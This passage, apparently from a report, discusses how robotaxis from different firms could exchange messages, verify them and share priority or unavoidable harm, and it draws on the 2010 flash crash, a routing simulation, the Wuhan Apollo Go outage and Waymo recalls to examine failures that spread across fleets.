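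The radio is fast enough for this. Gao and colleagues give a delay of 3 to 10 ms for direct 5G links and 10 to 100 ms for the older 4G version. Writing the message takes much longer. The open model that *FlashDrive* started from would need about 0.27 seconds for a message as long as the cyclist sentence. A request, an answer and a confirmation would take about 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. That would fit into the 1.8 seconds available from 40 metres, but not into the 0.7 seconds available from 25 metres. Longer reasoning, such as the explanations that *AUGUstus* writes, would fit into neither.

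Words can also be ambiguous. Gao and colleagues suggest emergency messages such as "Collision imminent, swerving right". When two cars meet head-on, the sender's right is the receiver's left, and a model that confused the two could steer its car into the other. A fixed-format message would avoid this by giving the path as coordinates. Short fixed messages are therefore better for moving cars, while language suits cars that have already stopped, as in the Austin stand-off, where taking a few seconds to write a message would have done no harm.

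### Who sent it, and is it true?

Brookings' *How autonomous vehicles can talk to one another* (2025), a podcast interview with Yong Liu of New York University, compares cars to mobile phones, which can communicate across makers if they follow the same standard. Liu expects the same of cars. A standard makes a message readable, but the receiving car also needs a way to determine whether to rely on it.

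Part of the answer to that question is a digital certificate. The Waymo car would use a secret key to compute a signature for each message. It would also send a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches for the matching public key. The Tesla's computer could then check that the signature fits both the message and the public key. If it does, the message came from a holder of the secret key and nobody altered it on the way. The network in Maricopa County uses a system of this kind, based on the IEEE 1609.2 standard.

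A message with a valid signature can still be false. A certified car with a broken sensor signs its errors like any other message, and a thief with a stolen key can sign anything. The other main check, comparing the message with the receiving car's own sensor readings, catches different problems than the signature check does.

| Problem at the junction | Certificate check | Check against the Waymo car's own sensors |
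|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor makes the Tesla report a position 10 m from its true one | Passes | Exposes the error if the Tesla is in view |
| An attacker without a valid key invents a Tesla | Fails | Exposes the invention if the place is in view |
| An attacker with a stolen key invents a Tesla | Passes | Exposes the invention if the place is in view |
| The Tesla reports its position correctly but overstates its urgency | Passes | Cannot help |

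In the simulated attacks on offloaded driving software, checks of this second kind helped the car reject false data before it caused a failure. Malicious cars that send bad updates pose a similar risk to the system Liu's group has simulated, in which 100 cars share what their recognition software has learned. Liu says defences developed for other peer-to-peer networks could be adapted.

Messages are most useful when they report something a car's own sensors cannot detect, but these are also the hardest to cross-check. If a parked lorry hides the Tesla, the Waymo car cannot check the Tesla's reported position. A second source, such as a roadside camera, would help. Without one, the Waymo car should treat the message as a warning and use it only to slow down. An attacker could still make it slow down for cars that do not exist, but the car's software could limit that harm by slowing it gently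 until its sensors confirm the danger.

A car can check that another is carrying out an agreed manoeuvre only as it happens. According to *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)*, manoeuvre messages make a car's plan clearer, but the receiving car's actions still depend on its own planner. If the Tesla accepts a request to give way, its planner must still apply the brakes, and the Waymo car should keep enough room to stop until that happens.

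### The gain from overstating urgency

Letting the more urgent trip go first is one of the main advantages negotiation could have over a fixed rule. But certificates and sensors cannot show how much a passenger minds waiting, and the operator has a reason to exaggerate the urgency, since customers like quick journeys. The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching text *Cooperative Agents* makes a similar point about AI assistants in general. Most people and companies would probably choose one that protects their own interests over one that always puts the common good first.

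As an example with invented numbers, suppose one trip in five is urgent. The penalty for waiting at a junction is 5 points for an urgent car and 1 point for any other car. If only one car claims urgency, it goes first. Otherwise, a coin toss decides. The table gives the average penalty per encounter.

| What the firms' cars do | Cost to Waymo | Cost to Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Both report truthfully | 0.58 | 0.58 |
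| Waymo's cars always claim urgency, Tesla's report truthfully | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| Both always claim urgency | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Waymo does better if its cars always claim urgency, whatever Tesla's cars do, and the same is true for Tesla. If both do this, each ends up with a cost of 0.90, the same as if the cars had exchanged no claims and always tossed a coin. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The method by Bai and colleagues has the same weakness because it adds up the costs of all the cars, so a firm that gave its own cars' delays extra weight would make other firms' cars give way more often.

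There would be even more incentive to claim falsely that a car cannot stop, because the other car would then have to give way. The Waymo car can often check such a claim. A Tesla 40 metres away at 50 km/h has plenty of room to stop, unless its brakes or tyres are in very poor condition. At 16 metres the claim would be plausible, and the Waymo car would have no time to dispute it.

A suitable fee for each claim of urgency would give the firms a reason to be honest. In the example, if the other firm's cars are truthful, a false claim saves a non-urgent car 0.5 points on average, and a true claim saves an urgent car 2.5. Any fee between those amounts makes honesty the better choice in both cases. The firms could share the proceeds equally, so that the fees cost them nothing overall. Limiting the number of claims each fleet can make per day would have a similar effect without money. One objection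 to fees is that a firm with rich customers could buy its way through every junction.

Another remedy is possible because fleets meet repeatedly, even if individual cars rarely do. Tesla's cars could ignore Waymo's claims once they became suspiciously frequent. In the example, Waymo gains 0.40 points per encounter while its exaggeration works and loses 0.32 per encounter once both firms ignore claims, so two encounters in which claims are ignored outweigh one successful exaggeration. This remedy requires cars to know which firm sent a message. Private cars may need certificates that change often, so that strangers cannot track them, but a robotaxi fleet has less reason to hide who owns its cars.

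A regulator could also audit the signed messages, much as Hejduk and colleagues proposed for the satellite operators' hub. If one trip in five is urgent, an honest firm should claim urgency in about 200 of 1,000 encounters, give or take 25. A firm that claimed it in 300 would stand out. But the regulator would have to know the true share of urgent trips, which may differ between a firm that drives people to airports and one that drives them to restaurants. It would also need a definition of "urgent" that it could check against trip records.

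The simplest way to remove the incentive to make false claims of urgency is to ignore all claims and use a fixed priority rule based on things both cars can observe, such as which one is on the right. An urgent car will then sometimes have to wait, and how much that matters depends on how common urgent trips are. If one trip in five is urgent, truthful claims would reduce the average cost of waiting by 36% compared with a coin toss. If one in fifty is urgent, the reduction would be only 7%, which would hardly justify fees and audits.

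Ambulances and fire engines are the strongest case for an exception, and a certificate can provide most of the proof needed. The Maricopa County system gives priority at traffic lights only to vehicles whose credentials authorise it, so an ordinary car gains nothing by claiming to be an ambulance. A dispatcher's records can prove that the ambulance is on an emergency call, which the certificate cannot.

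## When a collision can no longer be avoided

The Waymo car and the Tesla may not have time for negotiation or caution. Suppose they are driving towards each other at 50 km/h in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, each with one passenger in the back. They are 20 metres apart when their brakes take hold. Each needs 13.8 metres to stop and has only 10, so they will collide. Each car's software still controls how hard the car brakes and the angle at which it hits.

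If both cars brake as hard as they can in a straight line, each is travelling at 26 km/h when they collide. Either car could instead turn by about 15 degrees over the last 4 metres, so that the impact falls farther from its own passenger and closer to the other car's. Turning uses some of the tyres' grip and leaves less for braking, so a car that turns hits at about 30 km/h. The table gives invented figures for each passenger's risk of serious injury.

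| | Tesla brakes straight | Tesla turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Waymo car brakes straight** | Waymo 10%, Tesla 10% | Waymo 25%, Tesla 5% |
| **Waymo car turns** | Waymo 5%, Tesla 25% | Waymo 20%, Tesla 20% |

For both the Waymo and the Tesla, turning lowers the risk to the car's own passenger by 5 percentage points, whatever the other car does. If both firms program their cars to protect their own passengers, both cars turn and each passenger's risk is 20%, compared with 10% if both firms minimise the total harm and both cars brake straight. False claims of urgency create the same prisoner's dilemma, but each firm can learn from thousands of encounters whether the other cheats. Serious collisions between two firms' cars are too rare for firms to learn this way.

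### The case for one compulsory setting

In 2017 the philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that a dilemma of this kind justifies state regulation. They compared a personal ethics setting, which each car's user would choose, with a mandatory one, which the state would fix for all cars. Their argument, which Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises and criticises, has five steps:

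1. Some people who can choose will pick a setting that protects them at any cost to others.
2. People who were willing to be sacrificed for a greater number will realise that the selfish ones are taking advantage of them, and will switch.
3. Once nobody accepts any sacrifice, more people die on the roads and everyone's own risk rises.
4. Carmakers are unlikely to solve this by agreement, because they compete worldwide and their customers want protection.
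5. It is therefore in everyone's own interest that the state require all cars to minimise the harm to all the people affected.

The argument works for the two cars in the table because both passengers prefer a 10% risk to a 20% one. It is weaker when the cars carry different numbers of people. If the Waymo car had four passengers and the Tesla had one, minimising total harm could mean putting extra risk on the Tesla's passenger. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that cars carry well under 1.5 people on average, and that a car with four passengers would have to endanger at least four pedestrians before sacrificing its passengers made sense. People who usually ride alone would therefore bear more of the risk than families, and the rule might not be in their interest.

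Robotaxis also change the first step, because the firm, not the passenger, chooses the setting. A regulator could bind a handful of firms more easily than millions of owners. But a shared goal would not be enough, because on a street wide enough to swerve, the cars would still need a convention about which way to go.

Bracanović rejects both settings. A selfish personal setting treats other people merely as means to the passenger's survival. A mandatory setting does the same on the state's behalf and takes a moral decision away from the individual. It could also do harm indirectly, just as a surgeon who killed one healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones would save more lives that day but make people afraid of hospitals. Bracanović thinks a democratic vote would not answer these objections, because a majority can be wrong. He instead defends a car with no rules for choosing one life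 over another.

This criticism is most convincing when a car would steer into someone who was not in danger. It is less convincing in the narrow street, where both passengers are already in danger and a common rule would halve the risk to each. Even a car with no ethics setting would need a rule for braking and steering, and that rule would affect who gets hurt. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) argues for a mixture of mandatory and personal settings.

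### What people say they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan tested whether people would accept cars that minimise total harm. They ran six online surveys of US residents, recruiting participants through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paying them 25 cents each.

| Survey | Participants | Main result |
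|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | With a family member on board, the median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises casualties |
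| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among types of car, participants gave the one that sacrifices its passenger to save ten a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for other people and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law was below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 59 without such a law and 21 with it |

The participants wanted other people to have cars that minimise harm, but for themselves they preferred cars that protect their passengers, as the first two steps of Gogoll and Müller's argument predict. Bonnefon and colleagues reached a different conclusion about regulation, warning that a compulsory rule could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the switch to safer cars.

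An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose human drivers cause 10,000 deaths and automated cars would prevent 90% of them, the most optimistic estimate the researchers cite. If 10 of the remaining 1,000 deaths resulted from a choice between lives, and the rule prevented half of those, it would save five people. If the rule also kept 1% of drivers from switching to automated cars, 90 more people would die.

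The 2015 surveys asked about imaginary purchases, and about pedestrians rather than a second automated car. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, so they may care less about its programming. The approval figures may also depend on how researchers phrase the question. A later study by Bigman and Gray let participants choose to treat everyone equally. A 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reported that 81.6% still preferred to save more lives. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, checked the study's supplement and concluded that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% preferring equal treatment and 17.9% preferring to save more lives.

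### Rules against choosing victims

Germany's government asked a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives for guidelines on automated driving. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) requires designers to prevent such dilemmas wherever possible. If harm is unavoidable, cars must put human life before property and animals. They must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, or weigh one victim's life against another's. People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

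The commission did accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable if it lowers every road user's risk equally, before anyone knows who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. A rule that both cars brake straight would meet this condition, because it cuts each passenger's risk from 20% to 10%. A rule that counted passengers might not, because it could raise the risk for people who ride alone. The commission also refused to require anyone to sacrifice themselves for others. Its members could not fully agree on cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many can be saved.

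The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, forbids programming them to prioritize the protection of people inside the vehicle over people outside it. It also forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. The regulation, which the Commission has since amended, does not prescribe how two automated cars should share unavoidable harm, and it does not apply in Austin.

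### Distributing risk

A planner can also spread risk during ordinary driving, long before anyone has to choose a victim. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built one that generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk on each. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm to the person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate of harm depends largely on how abruptly the collision changes a vehicle's speed. For car A in a collision with car B, the change is

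Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed at impact and α is the angle between the cars' directions. If the Waymo car and the Tesla brake straight and have equal mass, each undergoes a change of 26 km/h. If the Waymo car weighs twice as much, the change is 17 km/h for the Waymo car and 35 km/h for the Tesla.

The planner rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless it has no alternative. It scores the others on comfort, progress and four principles of fairness: a low average risk, small differences in risk between people, a mild worst case, and less weight on the risk to people who caused the danger.

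The principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives two people a risk of 2 in 100,000 each, while another gives one of them no risk and the other 3 in 100,000. The second path has the lower average risk, but the first spreads risk more equally, so the choice depends on how much weight each principle gets. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests and left the final weights to public debate. Vehicles from two firms could therefore plan incompatible manoeuvres if the firms chose different weights.

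In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as a selfish planner did, but the highest risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can conflict, as Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) report in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner estimates every risk from its own car's point of view. For example, a driver who cannot see the automated car in the blind spot can predict its path with less certainty than the car's own software can.

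One study used 683 simulated scenarios to test a planner that estimates both the risk to its own car and the risk to other road users. Compared with a version that considered only the risk to its own car, it increased that risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. A version that considered only the risk to others did worst overall, because it put its own car in too much danger.

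In both studies the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react, so neither study tested what happens when two such planners meet. A fair planner also would not protect its passengers from another car's selfish planner. If the Waymo car braked in a straight line to keep the total harm low and the Tesla turned, the Waymo's passenger would face a 25% risk and the Tesla's 5%.

### Braking in lane

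Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, proposes that cars brake by default instead of swerving. Swerving endangers people who were not at risk, including some the car may not have detected, and a car that leaves the road may roll over. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, allows a car to swerve only if doing so is at least as safe as braking for everyone, does not cause another collision, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

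If two firms' cars brake in lane by default, each can predict what the other will do without exchanging messages or agreeing on the value of anyone's injuries. Braking in lane is also the best joint choice in the table, although other numbers could favour a turn. A car already halfway across a junction may do better to accelerate, because stopping would leave its doors in the other car's path. Swerving can prevent a collision altogether, as it may have done for the Tesla in Austin in February 2026. Braking in lane is therefore a suitable default when the car has found no clearly safe way out.

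No deployed system is publicly known to negotiate with another firm's system over how to distribute harm in a collision. The best evidence of a change would be a public statement by a robotaxi firm. Carmakers have commented on the simpler question of whom a single car should protect. Autohub reported in about 2016 that Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, had said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh human lives against each other. Daimler also said that it had not decided to favour the people in the car and that it aimed to avoid such dilemmas altogether.

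### When "unavoidable" depends on an earlier choice

The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026) argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling a crash unavoidable often hides an earlier decision to drive too fast for the situation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the child entered the road suddenly and that a human driver would probably have hit them at a higher speed. Koopman replied that such comparisons start when the child becomes visible, so they leave out whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

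A small difference in speed can determine whether a car hits someone. Suppose a child appears 8 metres ahead and the car starts braking 0.1 seconds later. At 30 km/h it stops about 2 metres short of the child, but at 40 km/h it hits the child at about 19 km/h.

Speed also creates the dilemma in the narrow street. If both cars had been going at 40 km/h, each would have needed only 8.8 metres to stop, and neither firm would have had to decide whom to protect. If only the Waymo car had slowed to 40, the two cars would have needed 22.6 metres between them to stop and would still have collided, though at a combined speed of 29 km/h instead of 52. Slowing down lengthens the trip for Waymo's passengers, while Tesla's passengers share the benefit, so each firm can still gain by letting the other slow down.

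Koopman's objection thus moves much of the problem to an earlier and more ordinary decision, the choice of speed. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* that conflicts like those in the rare dilemmas also arise in routine driving, when legality, efficiency and comfort favour different choices. Speed is easier to regulate because cars choose it constantly and anyone can measure it. A rule that every car in a narrow two-way street must be able to stop within half the distance it can see would have prevented the collision, provided both firms followed it. If the Tesla's brakes failed, the rule would not help, and the Waymo car might still have to choose how to take the impact.

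## Failures that spread from machine to machine

A collision in a narrow street harms the people in two cars, but some failures affect dozens or hundreds of machines. People often confuse three kinds of these larger failures.

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that makes many machines fail at once. For example, a faulty software update could make every Waymo car misread the same sign, even if the cars never interact.

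In a cascade, each machine's reaction triggers the next. Suppose the first car in a line brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and each car behind responds late, so it has to brake 10% harder than the one ahead. The ninth car behind the first has to brake at about 7 m/s², an emergency stop, and the cars after it may run out of grip. Larger gaps between the cars would prevent this.

In a harmful loop, machines change the conditions they then react to, and the harm grows even though each machine works as designed. Suppose two parallel roads each take 5 minutes to drive, plus a minute for every 10 cars on them. If 100 cars are all on the main road, it takes 15 minutes and the empty side road takes 5. All 100 switch to the side road, which then takes 15 minutes, so they all switch back. If only half had switched, each road would take 10 minutes. No car is faulty, so testing a single car would not reveal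 the problem.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented harmful loop between different firms' machines happened in the US stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

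The steep fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A mutual fund group wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls in share prices. Its program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
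| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts to sell, and high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and resell within moments) are among the first buyers |
| 2:41–2:44 | The high-frequency traders trade nearly 140,000 contracts and sell about 2,000 more than they buy, while the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but end up holding only about 200 more |
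| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then starts to recover |

High-frequency traders try to hold few contracts at any time, so their programs quickly resold what they had bought, often to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new buyers. The fund's program sold in proportion to volume, so if reselling doubled the volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program would sell 9,000 a minute instead of 4,500. It finished the sale in about 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

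The last part of the fall was too fast for a person to stop. Duffy (2010), then chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told the US Senate that the price had dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. More than 250 firms were active in the market during that hour. Many high-frequency traders put their computers in or near an exchange's data centre to save milliseconds, which is a form of edge computing. This lets each firm react sooner, but it also speeds up feedback loops between firms.

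The fund's program followed a fixed rule, and the official explanation does not depend on any program having been trained. The crash is therefore evidence about fast interaction rather than about trained models.

The fall then spread to the share markets. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) explained in *Crash Cart* that traders who profit from price differences between markets moved to other venues, and that the disruption was widespread within minutes. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before.

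### The dispute about the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted the official account of high-frequency firms passing contracts around. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed E-mini trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded as they had on the previous three days, with small holdings and high volume. That finding counts against blaming them for unusual behaviour, but their ordinary behaviour could still have formed a harmful loop under unusual conditions.

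In April 2015 US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts, according to Encyclopedia.pub. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. He later pleaded guilty to two counts. Sarao had placed thousands of E-mini orders just before the crash. These may have added to the pressure on the price, but one trader's orders could hardly have moved it so far unless other programs had reacted to them or to the falling price.

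### A stop that works without a diagnosis

The five-second pause did not require anyone to know the cause. The exchange's software paused trading to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The pause began when these orders would have led to trades outside a permitted price range. While it lasted, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The programs therefore could not pass contracts to one another, and other buyers had time to place orders.

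An order limit works earlier, on a single program. It might cap the number of contracts per minute or set a lowest acceptable price. If the fund had set its program to stop once the price had fallen 2%, the program would have stopped by 2:44, before the fastest reselling began. That would have removed one part of the loop, though it might not have prevented the crash, because other sellers would have remained.

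Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on automatic pauses for individual shares after large price moves. These safeguards did not prevent another disorderly day on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of their holdings. The pauses may have contributed, because traders can't easily value a fund while some of the shares it holds are not trading.

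A pause in the E-mini market worked well partly because one computer executed every trade and could stop them all at once. Pausing trades also creates no physical danger. Roads have no central computer that can stop all the cars, and stopping a car in traffic creates a new danger.

### Cars that forget blocked roads

Saifullah and Palmer (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing*, simulated a different kind of loop, in which cars keep returning to blocked junctions. Their road network had 86 junctions and 161 one-way links. They varied the number of cars (15, 35 or 55), the number of blocked junctions (6 or 20), the trip pattern (left to right, or random) and the cars' response to an obstacle (six options). They ran each of the 72 combinations at least three times. Each obstacle cleared after 10 seconds.

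| What the cars do | Average trip | Average waiting time | Route recalculations per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet no obstacles | 19 s | 0 s | 0 |
| Wait for the obstacle to clear | 36 s | 17 s | 0 |
| Tell one another about obstacles, but still wait | 37 s | 15 s | 3.1 |
| Tell one another, and change route after 8 s without remembering obstacles | 105 s | 65 s | 9.8 |
| Remember all reported obstacles and plan around them | 32 s | 9 s | 1.6 |
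| Remember them, and also change route after 8 s | 33 s | 8 s | 1.7 |

A car with no memory would meet an obstacle, take another route, meet a second obstacle and then choose the shortest way round it, which led back to the first. Some cars circled like this for 30 to 60 seconds, and some did not arrive within the 300-second limit. The fix was a shared list of blocked junctions, which each car removed from its map before planning a route.

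The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 682% in travel time, comes from the hardest left-to-right case, with 55 cars and 20 obstacles. It compares cars without memory (186 seconds) with cars on a clear road (24 seconds). Cars that simply waited took 55 seconds and those with the shared list took 45, so the list saved less time than the headline figure suggests. The design also favoured waiting, because a car that changed route after 8 seconds did so 2 seconds before the way cleared.

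The simulation is weak evidence that such loops spread between cars. Driving time on each link was constant, so the cars could not delay one another by crowding a road. Saifullah and Palmer argue that more cars made the loops worse, because more messages triggered more route changes. With 20 obstacles and left-to-right trips, the average time rose from 158 seconds for 15 cars to 173 for 35 and 186 for 55. With random trips, it fell from 207 seconds to 104 and then rose to 148. The main cause of the loops was probably each car's lack of memory. Real congestion could add a loop between cars, as in the example of the two parallel roads.

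A shared list also creates a new common cause of failure. In the simulation, a car kept every reported obstacle on its list for the rest of its trip, so one false or outdated report would have kept the whole fleet away from an open road. Saifullah and Palmer suggest that reports expire and that several cars confirm an obstacle before others rely on it.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Robotaxis from the Apollo Go service of the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in traffic across Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They preliminarily counted more than 100 cars and blamed a "system malfunction" (Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026)). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze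 mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) noted that the cars did not pull over. Some stood in the middle lane of elevated ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. Local media reported that people were stuck for nearly two hours (The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Police reported no injuries, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles that had rear-ended stopped robotaxis.

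The most likely cause is a lost connection. A police officer at the scene said around 100 cars had lost their signal at the same time, according to Financial News (2026). A commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk response. An automated vehicle that cannot continue safely tries to reach a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partly restarted in the suburbs.

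If that explanation is right, this was a common-cause failure in cars whose sensors and on-board computers may all have been working. Cars that make their decisions on board can still fail together if they all stop when the same server stops responding. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which stopped many Waymo cars, had a different trigger but a similar effect.

A stopped car is especially dangerous on a fast road. Suppose a lorry changes lanes and reveals a stationary robotaxi 40 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 80 km/h. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 33 metres before it starts to brake, then hits the robotaxi at about 72 km/h.

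### What a pre-set stop could be on a road

The safest time to stop a car is before its trip begins, because no one is left stranded in a moving lane. In May 2026 Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars that had driven into flooded areas, and a day later it suspended freeway trips in several cities (SFist, 2026). A firm could make such suspensions automatic, with a fixed trigger such as a flood warning or a set number of similar errors in a day, but they only work for dangers the firm can detect in time.

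How a car already in traffic should respond depends on what has failed. If it has only lost its connection, it can use its own sensors to drive to a safe place. In two minutes at 50 km/h it covers about 1.7 kilometres, often far enough to reach an exit or a side street. China's draft mandatory safety standard, completed in June 2026, requires the on-board system to respond reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to the ifeng commentary. If the car has lost its sensors, it may have to stop in its lane, but sensor failures are likely to affect far fewer cars at once than the loss of a shared server.

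Limits on repeated actions, like the limit on reversals in TCAS, are the closest equivalent of order limits. A car could be allowed to change route only once per traffic jam, and two cars that had both braked and released their brakes twice at a junction could be required to stop and apply a tie-break rule. In the two-road example, it would be enough for each car to switch with probability one half, because about 50 would then move and each road would take about 10 minutes.

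An exchange's pause covers every firm at once, but none of these measures does. The nearest equivalent is an order from a regulator. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered active construction zones, and Waymo then halted freeway driving across the US (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). But the ban applied to one firm, and officials imposed it after repeated incidents, so it was neither automatic nor fast.

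### One update for the whole fleet

A fault in shared software affects every car that runs it, and so does the repair. In the US, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and correct it, a process known as a recall. For a robotaxi fleet, the correction is usually a software update that doesn't require a garage visit.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of one such fault. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. This led some cars that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that they might be blocking it and drive on while its red lights were still flashing. All 3,067 of Waymo's driverless cars had the release. The first known case was on 22 September, and the cars received 12 traffic citations but hit no one. Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November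 and filed the recall in December.

The repair was quick, but it may not have worked. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had fixed the problem, because most of the school bus violations it knew of had happened after the update (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations for these violations since March.

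Waymo has also had to fix how its cars handle construction zones more than once. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. It restricted freeway driving the next day and updated all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June. In November it announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

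A firm can limit the damage by installing new software in a few cars first, but such a trial can easily miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million miles, 100 cars driving 100 miles a day will take about 100 days to encounter it. A fleet of 4,000 will encounter it every two or three days. Koopman made a similar point in comments reported by The Next Web, saying that problems a firm could ignore in a small fleet start to matter at around a hundred cars.

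### One supplier or several

Cities could reduce common-cause failures by having robotaxis from several firms on their streets. The table assumes that each firm has an equal share of a city's robotaxis and that the firms' cars mix evenly.

| Firms | Share of robotaxis that one firm's fault can stop | Share of robotaxi encounters that involve two firms | Pairs of firms whose cars must coordinate |
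|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 10 |

More firms do not necessarily mean fewer stopped cars in total, because five firms may have five times as many outages as one firm, each a fifth of the size. But smaller outages are easier to handle. If rescue crews can clear 50 cars an hour, the last passengers wait two hours when 100 cars stop at once, but one hour in each of two separate outages of 50.

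Having different suppliers also helps less than the table suggests if the firms depend on the same mobile network, cloud company or traffic lights, or if they behave alike. The 250 or more firms in the E-mini market owned separate programs, but this did not prevent the loop because many of the fastest used similar strategies.

A single supplier makes coordination easier because one engineering team can give every car the same tie-break rule without having to test it against other firms' software.

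Aviation avoids much of this conflict by standardising only the messages and the priority rule that TCAS and ACAS X share. Waymo and Tesla could do the same. Their cars would then follow the same rule at a junction, but a fault in one firm's planner would not affect the other's cars.

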